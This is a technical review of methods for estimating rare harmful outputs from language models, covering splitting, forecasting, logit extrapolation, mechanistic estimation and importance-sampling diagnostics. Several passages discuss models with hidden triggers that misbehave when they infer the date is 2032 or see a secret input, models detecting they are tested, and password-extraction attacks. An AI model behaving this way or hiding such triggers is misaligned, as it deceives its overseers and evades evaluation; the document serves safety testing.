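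This method needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on two kinds of wasteful behaviour, very long responses and endless repetition, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. Both behaviours come in degrees, so they are well suited to splitting. Eshra and colleagues report computing probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, but so few can give only a rough estimate. If the 200 were divided into four steps of 50 prompts, with one prompt in ten reaching the next level at each step, the relative standard error would be about 85%, even if all the prompts were independent. The rates also describe prompts generated by this procedure, which Eshra and colleagues distinguish from the prompts a deployed model receives.

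### Splitting responses while the model writes them

Splitting is simpler when the randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens. Two copies of a half-written response soon diverge as the model continues them, so no random walk is needed. Liu and colleagues use a version called weighted ensemble sampling, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other.

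The program starts a fixed number of responses and gives each an equal share of the total probability as its weight. The model extends all of them to a checkpoint, and the program groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. The program then draws about the same number of responses from each group, whatever the group's total weight. It draws them at random with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the responses drawn. The model extends these to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats. Once the responses are complete, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of those that the judge marks as failures.

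In this example round of four partial stories, a failure is a violent ending. Three openings look calm and one looks tense, so the calm group and the tense group get two places each.

| Partial story | Group | Weight before | Copies drawn | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a girl finds a red ball | Calm | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| B: a girl finds an old hat | Calm | 0.25 | 0 | – |
| C: a girl finds a kitten | Calm | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
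| D: a girl hears a man shouting | Tense | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |

The calm group still has a total weight of 0.75, now divided between two stories, and the tense group still has 0.25. The model explores two continuations of story D, where ordinary sampling would have explored one. If one of them ends violently, the estimate is 0.125, whereas ordinary sampling with four stories could not give any estimate between zero and 0.25. Each further round can divide the weight of the most dangerous stories again, so a small population can estimate very low probabilities.

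### Why any grouping is right on average

Suppose a partial response has weight w, its group has total weight W, and the group gets n places. Each place goes to this response with probability w/W, and whatever fills the place gets weight W/n. The total weight this response's copies will have, on average, is

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

The number of places and the group's total weight both cancel, so each partial response keeps its original weight on average. Because the original model also writes every continuation, the final estimate is unbiased even if the program assigns the groups at random. The samples do not depend on one definition of failure, so a tester can reuse them when the definition changes.

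The grouping still has a large effect on precision. Suppose story B looks calm but has a 40% chance of ending violently. It should contribute 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to the estimated rate. In four runs out of nine, B gets neither of the calm group's places and contributes nothing. In another four, it gets one place and contributes 0.15 on average, and in the remaining run it gets both and contributes 0.3 on average. The average across runs is still 0.1, but any single run is far off.

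Liu and colleagues derive a formula for this variance. At each checkpoint, a group with probability π that receives a share α of the places contributes

(π²/α) × (U + V).

U measures how much the chance of failure will change for a typical response in the group before the next checkpoint. V measures how much that chance already differs between the group's members. A group with 1% of the probability and 25% of the places contributes 1/25 as much as it would with 1% of the places. The other group then has 99% of the probability but only 75% of the places, so its contribution rises by a third. Giving the small group extra places helps only if most of the uncertainty about failure lies in that group.

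### Which signals to group by

Ideally, splitting would group partial responses by their true chance of ending in failure, but nobody knows that chance. The judge's score for the text so far can serve as a substitute, but it measures how harmful the text already is, and the first few words of a response usually reveal very little. Most openings get similar scores, so the groups mix harmless stories with ones that will turn toxic.

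The model's internal activations can be more informative at this stage. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which activations early in a response helped predict whether the finished response would be safe. Their program therefore first sorts partial responses into clusters with similar activations. At a later checkpoint, when the text gives a better indication of how the response will end, the program switches to the judge's score. Changing the signal partway through doesn't bias the estimate, because the estimate is right on average however the partial responses are grouped.

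An outside tester who can continue partly written responses but cannot see activations could use the judge's score throughout, or use a separate model to cluster the partial responses by meaning.

### A twofold gain at one in 100,000

Liu and colleagues tested these choices on the same story prompt they used to test steering. The model continues this prompt with toxic text 12 times in a million. They ran each version 40 times, again with 14,336 samples per run. In the table, a gain of 2 means that ordinary sampling would need twice as many samples to reach the same precision.

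| How the program formed groups | Gain over ordinary sampling | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (average over all tokens), then score | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| Activations (latest token, two layers), then score | 2.02 | 5.9% |
| Activations (latest token, one layer), then score | 1.01 | 8.8% |
| Score throughout | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| Random | 0.18 | 91.2% |

Even the best version falls far short of the several-hundredfold gain expected from the arithmetic of steps at this failure rate. Its estimates were typically off by about 1.6 times the true rate, compared with 2.4 times for ordinary sampling. Its main practical advantage was that it seldom returned zero. These versions were also selected from a larger number that the researchers tried, so a tester who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

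Grouping by score throughout made 97% of the finished stories toxic, but it was less precise than ordinary sampling, probably because many of those stories continued the same few openings. Their effective sample size was about 750, which would mean an error of around 4% if the draws were independent, but the estimates varied by almost four times the true rate. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it does not account for failures that share an opening.

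The researchers also tried the method on the three categories of harmful request from their steering test. For the two categories where failures were more common, the estimates varied about as much as those from ordinary sampling would, or slightly more. For the third, with a failure rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much. That fits the expectation that splitting helps more with rarer failures, but each figure comes from only five runs.

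### Learning which openings lead to failure

Another option is to train a predictor of failure. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a "twist function" that predicts from a partial response how likely it is to end in the outcome of interest. The method is mainly for generating particular kinds of text, such as undesirable outputs for red-teaming, but it also estimates how often the original model would produce them.

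After each new token, the program gives every partial response the weight

(original probability of the token / probability used to draw it) × (new prediction / previous prediction).

If the original model draws the tokens, the first ratio is 1 and the weight is the new prediction divided by the old one. Suppose two partial responses each have a predicted failure chance of 1 in 1,000, and then one prediction rises to 1 in 100 while the other falls to 1 in 10,000. Their weights are 10 and 0.1. The program draws the next set of partial responses in proportion to these weights, so the first gets a hundred times as many copies as the second on average. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the prediction. The program averages the weights at each step and multiplies the averages to estimate the failure rate.

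Bad predictions make this estimate noisier, as in weighted ensemble sampling, but they do not bias it. Each prediction multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next, so the predictions cancel over a whole response, leaving only the verdict. A perfect predictor would remove the noise if the program also used it to choose tokens.

Zhao and colleagues recommend using the predictions to choose tokens, by multiplying the original model's probability for each token by the predicted chance of failure after it. The method can work without this step but may need a very large number of partial responses. Adding the step means the program no longer samples from the unaltered model, so the method combines splitting with the biased sampling of the previous section.

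Training the predictor is hard when failures are rare, because ordinary responses contain few or no failures to learn from. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* describes the same difficulty with any output that the original model is unlikely to write. The paper proposes retraining the model repeatedly on its own guided output, so that each version is more likely to produce the wanted text than the last. On the toxic-story prompt, the twisted method's estimates varied by about 3.5 times the true rate, which is worse than ordinary sampling.

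*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026), by four of the five researchers who later proposed the weighted ensemble method, builds up to the failure through a series of increasingly rare intermediate events. This helps because mild cases are common enough to learn from. If one story in ten is slightly unpleasant, ordinary samples contain plenty of examples, and a predictor trained on them can guide the program to the nastier stories it needs for the next level. The researchers now present the weighted ensemble as a way to avoid this training.

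### Failures without warning signs

All these methods need some way to tell which partial results are closer to failure. If a failure comes without warning, there are no intermediate stages to use.

An agent might have the same one-in-a-million chance of issuing a destructive command at the end of every task, however the task has gone so far. All runs are equally dangerous until that point, so no grouping can separate the ones that will fail from the rest. By the variance formula above, splitting can at best match ordinary sampling here, and it will usually do worse. If the program gives half its places to a group with 1% of the probability, it needs almost twice as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. The random groups in the story experiment show how much effort a program can waste when its signal doesn't predict failure.

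Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by using activations. A failure may give no warning in the text and still be detectable inside the model, and in their experiment groups based on activations reduced the variance at most checkpoints. They also point out that a poor signal leaves the estimate unbiased, but a tester with a poor signal and only one run will most likely get an estimate of zero.

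Some indirect evidence suggests that sudden changes of direction are less common than they appear. In *Forking Fast*, Geiger (2026) restarted a model's reasoning many times from different points to study how its likely answer changes. With few restarts, the odds seem to jump from one step to the next, but with more restarts they settle into stable patterns, and most of the jumps turn out to be sampling noise. If failures develop in the same way, there should usually be intermediate stages that splitting can use. But Geiger studied answers to questions, and a one-in-a-million failure could well be an exception.

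Parulekar and Liu's margin instead measures how close the model came to a failure that did not happen. Two inputs can both produce harmless output while one brings the target token much closer to being the model's top choice. This works for single-token failures, but if a model is trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains an exact password, the margin might not change when the prompt contains half of it. Training an altered model needs no intermediate steps, so it can work better for some abrupt failures, as long as the tester knows which token or command to look for.

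## Estimating failure rates without reweighting

Reweighting and splitting both have to produce failures before they can estimate how common those failures are. Some researchers think this is unnecessary, because failure probabilities often follow a regular trend that a tester can measure where failures are common and extend to where they are rare. The Alignment Research Center has a more basic objection, that searches may never find the failures that matter most.

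### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A model that refuses a harmful request usually has some small chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. These probabilities vary between queries, and the largest ones show how close the model came to failing, even when no test query produced a failure. A bigger deployment will include queries more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous they will be by extrapolating how the largest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of queries.

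They convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

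log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

A program fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share of queries above a given score to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one query in n should exceed.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that a test of 1,000 queries produces no failures, but the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the tester forecasts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should have at least 10⁻¹.

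Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions for making it. Most experiments counted only one specific sentence of instructions as a failure, because a single run of the model gives the exact probability of a given sentence, however small. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

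The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when projecting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores instead of the top ten. The forecasts from the top ten scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about fiftyfold, so those outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

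To get from individual queries to a whole deployment, Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of at least one failure,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which for rare failures is close to the number of queries times the failure rate. From 1,000 test queries, the average error for deployments of up to 500,000 was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about twentyfold. The combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

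A more realistic experiment counted any response from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key word from the instructions. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But measuring the elicitation probabilities took at least a million responses, 100 or more to each of 10,000 queries. Even then, 100 responses are too few to estimate probabilities far below 1% well. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for this step, so the two approaches could work together.

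Jones and colleagues argue that a search for failures can turn up examples too rare to matter and can miss others by exploring the wrong kinds of input. A forecast needs no biased distribution or weights, only a sample of queries like those the model will receive. Its weakness is how far it must extrapolate. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than a million times larger than a 1,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking a forecast at that scale would mean running billions of queries.

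### Kinds of failure that the test set lacks

The ten highest scores can describe only the kinds of failure that produced them. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts to show when this matters. Chance variation in the fitted scores and in the worst deployment query makes the forecast too high on average, and therefore cautious, for almost any settings a tester would choose. A bend in the true curve can make the forecast too high or too low. The dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of input with a high failure probability is missing from the test but appears in deployment, because the forecast is then likely to be too low.

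In one of their experiments, such inputs make up about 0.15% of the total. A test of 100 inputs would contain none of them about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 2,000 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. Reweighting can miss a kind of failure in much the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum nevertheless prefer extrapolation, partly because choosing a good biased distribution requires much of the knowledge the test is supposed to provide. They also point out that reweighting deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if they do real harm.

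They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. At each step, the training program randomly divides a pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecasts the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast, which they call the forecastability loss.

On its own, this training often made the model predictable by making it fail more. In one example run, the forecast before training implied that the worst prompt would make the model reveal a password 35% of the time, but the true rate was 93%. After training, the forecast was almost exactly right, but the true rate had risen to 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk and add a penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

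The researchers tested the full method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, and a few were much stronger, computer-optimised attacks. Training with their method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Training the model directly to keep the password made it just as safe, but reduced the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's ordinary behaviour far more. On a navigation task with fully visible traps, the two kinds of training improved the forecast about equally until the researchers added a simple correction fitted to past errors, which helped their own method more.

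The remedy works for kinds of failure that the developer already knows about. The researchers tested the trained model on new passwords, but the attacks came from the same families as those in training. A kind of attack that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the training pool and the test. Schwarzer and Niekum also acknowledge that they built the rare failures into both experiments artificially, and that naturally arising failures may behave differently.

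### Extending a trend from a less safe model

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and extend a trend across models. Logit Path Extrapolation, which researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire proposed in May 2026, starts with the tested model and a less safe version of it. For every possible next token, it blends the two models' logits:

blended logit = α × (original's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe version's logit).

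The blend is the less safe version at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester measures how often the blend answers harmfully at values of α where harmful answers are common. In the researchers' experiments, the logarithm of this rate fell in a roughly straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. If the blend answers harmfully 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% of the time at α = 0.6, extending the line gives estimates of 0.3% at α = 0.8 and 0.03% for the original model.

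A simple case suggests why the line might be straight. If a single early token decides whether the model refuses or complies, blending the logits makes the log odds of compliance exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, its odds and probability are nearly equal, so the log probability is nearly linear too. Longer responses involve many such choices, so for them the straight line is only an observed pattern.

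The researchers used Qwen 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. From 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, they kept those that the original model never answered harmfully in 100 attempts. They then tested how well each method could distinguish requests that the original model answered harmfully at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never did. Extrapolation performed as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also performed better than importance sampling.

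This test measures whether a method ranks requests correctly, so estimates that were all ten times too high would score as well as accurate ones. It also puts importance sampling at a disadvantage, because the responses came directly from the less safe version, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

Extrapolation can also miss a kind of failure that is no more common in the less safe version. Suppose the original model complies in one way once in a million attempts and in another way four times in a million. The less safe version complies in the first way 90% of the time, but in the second way no more often than the original does. At the blends where compliance is common, nearly all of it is of the first kind, so extrapolation gives a rate of one in a million when the true rate is five in a million. The second kind becomes more common than the first only when α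 reaches about 0.9, where each occurs about once in 200,000 responses, so a hundred responses at each blend would not reveal the bend in the line. Mixing several kinds of failure in this way always curves the line upwards towards the original model, so extrapolation tends to underestimate the model's failure rate.

### Failures that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that methods which depend on finding a catastrophic input cannot give confidence that none exists, even with a very large testing budget, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Wu and Hilton apply this argument to reweighting. Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, so it is at least as hard as finding them, and if the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero.

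In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Red-teamers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might notice that other details are wrong and infer that it is being tested. The red-teamers would have no failures to reweight unless they could produce articles convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour.

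Cryptography provides a cleaner case in which estimating the probability of a failure is easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that is easy to compute but infeasible to work backwards from. If one particular output counts as a failure, no known search can find an input that produces it. The probability is still easy to estimate. The hash behaves like a random number, so each output should appear about once in 2²⁵⁶ inputs, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷ of the time.

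The Center hopes to do something similar by examining a model's internal workings. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features of the model are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and a tester can work this out from ordinary inputs. In the 2032 example, testers could randomise the names and events in the articles without knowing which combination would be convincing. If the model checks three details to determine the year, the estimator might show that all three checks could succeed together, even if no one finds an article that passes them all.

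Such estimates could be useful even if they were imprecise. The Center argues that a model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm will cause it far more often than a harmless model would by accident. An estimate that is wrong by several orders of magnitude could still be enough to tell the two apart.

### Recombining parts of activations

Wu and Hilton tested this idea by estimating how often a small model's top prediction is a particular token. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activation for n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two parts. One part, a, lies along a single direction, chosen because moving the activation a relatively short distance in that direction makes the target token the top prediction. The other part, b, is the rest of the activation.

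The method chooses the split so that a and b are uncorrelated in the sample, then assumes they are independent. Under that assumption, the a from any input could have occurred with the b from any other, so n real activations yield n² synthetic ones. The estimated rate is the share of synthetic activations for which the target token scores highest.

Suppose the model produces the target only when both parts, a and b, take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 30,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two of each, but almost certainly no input with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which four or five produce the target. The estimate is therefore about one in 900 million, though a sample of this size would normally be far too small to detect anything so rare.

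The program can avoid checking billions of pairs one by one because every token's logit changes at a constant rate as a moves along its direction. For a given b, the target therefore has the highest logit over a single continuous range of a. The program sorts the values of a once and looks up how many fall within the range for each b.

Recombining helps only if both parts contribute to the unusual behaviour. If the target required a one-in-a-billion value of a alone, 65,536 inputs would not contain that value, and no pairing could create it. The estimate can also be badly wrong if a and b are uncorrelated on ordinary inputs but related in the extreme cases that matter.

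In Wu and Hilton's tests, Quadratic Logit Decomposition clearly beat ordinary sampling but did worse than both importance sampling methods. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, barely beat the best constant guess. Hilton explains that the team had first modelled the logits as normally distributed, but the tails did not fit, and splitting the activations in two turned out to be the useful part.

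Wu and Hilton still prefer to work on methods of this kind, partly because developers could use them to train a model against failures they have never seen. A developer can train a model to lower its estimated failure rate, but if the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training against them, which developers already do. Methods of this kind don't need to find any failures to make an estimate.

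### Estimates that use no samples at all

The Center has since moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whatever a tester can estimate by random sampling, a "mechanistic" method can estimate at least as well with the same amount of computation. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is that the method not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a tester using sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A tester using a mechanistic method could conclude this only if something in the network's structure explained the outputs.

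Knowing the structure could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, direct sampling needs about 10¹⁸ tests, while measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. Someone has to find the structure first, and the conjecture therefore assumes that the method receives a written explanation of the network. Hilton gives the example of a hidden trigger, which may be impossible to detect efficiently unless someone points it out.

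Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have since outperformed ordinary sampling in a limited setting. They study multilayer perceptrons with random weights and random inputs. These are basic neural networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs, rather than running individual inputs through the network, and calculates approximately how each layer changes the activations' averages, correlations and some higher-order measures of departure from a normal distribution.

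They tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. At that probability, 5,695 ordinary samples would include no such output about 99% of the time. The method outperformed every alternative they tested at probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

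These networks were untrained, and the method's accuracy depends on their weights being random. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. When estimating average outputs, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four, but its most elaborate version did worse than sampling for those with eight. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms, again using networks with random weights.

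Trained models are much harder because training creates structure that the estimator has to account for. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, proposes watching the training process and recording new structure as it forms. Inspecting the finished model may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. According to the post, the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

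### A measurement or a training signal

Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Center, doubts in the LessWrong essay *Low Probability Estimation* that the programme can produce usable probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always appeared together, the rate would be two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The actual rate depends on how often people write prompts with all three properties, which researchers cannot learn by examining the model.

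According to Matolcsi, the Center usually replies that an estimate need only reflect what the model "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi thinks this limit is reasonable but reports still being unclear on what it means after a year at the Center. A model probably does not know, in any sense, how often its users will provoke it into some odd misbehaviour, so an estimate held to this standard would be little help in predicting how often that happens.

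The 2026 account's partial answer is to study real prompts by ordinary sampling and use mechanistic methods only on the model. Training may have made the model look safe, but it does not affect the people who write the prompts. In Matolcsi's example, testers could search a very large collection of prompts for the three properties without running the model on any of them. They would still need a reliable way to recognise the properties, which may not match any concept that people have a name for. The Center has done little concrete work on real data so far.

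Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimate as a training signal. An attacker would look for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is relatively high, and the developer would train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate would not have to match the rate in real use, so the unknown correlations would matter less. Matolcsi thinks research on much simpler tools of this kind could be fairly useful.

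The estimate would still have to reflect the real danger. Otherwise, training might lower the estimate without making the model safer. The attacker would also have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs that includes the trigger, without knowing what it is. Matolcsi uses an example from Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution people could write today would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimator would therefore report a negligible risk, and training against such a weak signal would probably leave the behaviour unchanged.

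Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution they cannot sample from, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. They could also specify prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048 and estimate the failure rate on those. They would need an estimator that works on inputs nobody can produce, and they would already have to suspect that the factors are the trigger.

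## Whether the weights can reveal failures the sample missed

Reweighting needs examples of failures, and the Alignment Research Center objects that a search may never find the ones that matter most. A tester who accepts this might still hope that the importance weights, or some statistic calculated from them, will look wrong if the sample has missed an important kind of failure. Much of the disagreement about reweighting is about whether that hope is justified. An unreliable estimate does little harm if the tester knows it is unreliable, but one that looks precise and is a sixth of the true rate could persuade a developer to release a model it should have held back.

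### A trigger hidden among ordinary prompts

In the two-group example, the model failed on 2% of dangerous prompts and never on ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate was 2 in a million. Suppose a harmless-looking phrase, which appears in 0.001% of traffic, always makes the model fail. Nobody knows about the phrase, so the prompts that contain it belong to the ordinary group. They add 10 failures per million prompts, which brings the true rate to 12 in a million.

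The tester runs the same 1,000 tests as before, half from each group. The 500 ordinary prompts have only a 0.5% chance of including the phrase, so there are two typical outcomes:

| | Run that misses the phrase | Run that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Failures found | about 10 | about 11 |
| Estimated failure rate | 2 in a million | 2,002 in a million |
| Effective number of failures | 10 | 1 |
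| Largest share of the failures' total weight | 10% | 99.9% |
| Estimated relative standard error | 31% | 100% |

When the phrase does turn up, the failure has the weight of an ordinary prompt, just under 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of the other failures. Divided by the 1,000 tests, this weight adds 2,000 in a million to the estimate, making it about 170 times too high. The average over many runs is 0.995 × 2 + 0.005 × 2,002, or 12 in a million, so the estimate is unbiased. But if 200 companies ran this test on models with the same flaw, none would report a rate close to the true one. About 199 would report 2 in a million, and one would report 2,002.

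The relative standard error over all runs is about 12, so the typical error is about 12 times the true rate. For 1,000 ordinary samples, it is about 9. Reweighting does worse here because half the tests use dangerous prompts, which leaves fewer chances of drawing the phrase.

Ordinary sampling also misses the phrase in 99% of runs, but it is less misleading because it nearly always returns zero, and a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tests knows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The reweighted run gives a definite figure, and a standard 95% confidence interval based on ten equally weighted failures would extend from about 1.0 to 3.7 in a million, well below the true rate.

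The statistics in the table look alarming only in the run that finds the phrase. A tester who reran the experiment until the weights looked normal, or threw out the one enormous weight as a fluke, would discard the only evidence of the problem.

### Why even weights do not prove good coverage

The variance formula includes a χ² divergence, which measures how far the failures in the biased sample differ from the ideal mix. Its true value in this example is nearly 1,400, but in 99.5% of runs the value calculated from the observed failures is zero, because they all have the same weight.

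Yang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small artificial example with a known χ² divergence. Their biased distribution concentrates on one side of the region where failures occur and puts little probability on the other. Most batches contain no samples from that other side, so most estimates of χ² fall far below the true value. Poor coverage therefore makes the estimate less reliable.

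The effective sample size has the same weakness, since it too depends only on the observed weights. It stays high when a search finds one kind of failure over and over.

In the same artificial example, Yang and colleagues could measure the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence well from small batches, but the hidden phrase would make this check fail too. Failures on dangerous prompts make up nearly all of the biased sample's failures but only a sixth of the real ones, so the reversed divergence is about log 6, or 1.8. Calculating that value requires the true failure rate. A tester who instead uses the run's own estimate of two in a million gets zero. Yang and colleagues use this divergence to restrain training and state that it cannot guarantee coverage.

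### How many tests would be enough

One could instead ask how large a sample must be before missing a kind of failure becomes unlikely. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a formula. To estimate a rare event's probability to within a small fraction of its true value, a tester needs roughly exp(D) samples, where

D = Σ q*(x) log[q*(x)/q(x)].

Here q is the biased distribution, q* is the ideal one, which contains only failures, in their true proportions, and D is the KL divergence of q* from q. The estimate will probably be too low if there are many fewer than exp(D) samples, and will probably be close if there are many more. This rule works well when log(q*/q) is similar for most real failures.

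In the original two-group example, q*/q is 100 for every failure. The formula gives 100 tests, so 1,000 is more than enough. With the hidden phrase, the ratio is about 17 for a failure on a dangerous prompt and 167,000 for a failure caused by the phrase. The formula now gives about 36,000 tests, which is still too few, because a sample of that size has only about a one-in-six chance of including the phrase at all. The formula averages the logarithms of the two ratios, so it understates how hard the second kind of failure is to find.

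Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this rule with an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate. For a failure drawn at random from those that occur in deployment, the ratio q*/q must almost always be small compared with the number of tests. In the example, five-sixths of deployment failures have a ratio of 167,000, so the tester needs many times that number of tests. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 14 million tests, compared with about 8 million for ordinary sampling.

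Each failure found adds to the estimate a fraction of the true rate equal to q*/q divided by the number of tests. The condition therefore means that the sample is too small if finding a single typical real failure could change the estimate drastically.

Beh and colleagues also show how strong the bias must be when ordinary sampling is inadequate. With 1,000 tests and a failure rate of 12 in a million, ordinary sampling would find 0.012 failures on average. The biased distribution must therefore make a typical real failure much more than 1/0.012, or about 83, times as likely. In the example, it makes failures on dangerous prompts 5,000 times as likely, but it makes the phrase only half as likely as in real traffic.

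These results explain why estimates go wrong, but a tester cannot easily use them to check an estimate, because applying them requires knowledge of the failures that occur in deployment, including the ones the sample missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that it would be pointless to ask practitioners to calculate the required sample size from a distribution they are using importance sampling to learn about.

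### What other checks on the weights can detect

People often estimate the variance from the sample and stop sampling when it is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check can fail. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below the tolerance. Since some problems need far more samples than that, the check must sometimes pass too early. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, more than 10³⁰⁰ for a tolerance of 0.1, but they also give a practical example. They reweighted simulated sets of 100 fair-coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity known to equal 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was a misleading guide to the real error.

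They conclude that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate result but does not guarantee one. They doubt that estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence would work better, because that check also relies on accurate importance sampling and is likely to fail when the importance sampling estimate does.

Chatterjee and Diaconis instead suggest looking at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. If the average share is below a threshold such as 1%, the tester accepts the sample size. This test detected the problem with the coins, but they also describe a case in which it fails. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the biased distribution makes them all equally likely. The target distribution gives half its probability to one outcome and divides the rest equally among the others. A run of 1,000 samples has only a 0.1% chance of including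 that one outcome. If the run misses it, all the weights are equal and the largest share is 0.1%. The average over many runs is about 0.2%, well below the threshold, although nearly every run misses half of the target distribution.

The most widely applicable check on the weights may be the Pareto diagnostic, which Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, developed for general statistical use. It tries to work out from the largest observed weights whether much larger ones are likely to exist. With 1,000 samples, a program takes the 95 or so largest weights and fits a curve to them, called a generalised Pareto distribution. The fitted shape, k, describes how heavy the tail is:

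- Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance, and the usual estimates of error apply.
- Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates are still usable if the program replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve.
- Above 0.7, the program warns that the estimate is likely to be unstable.

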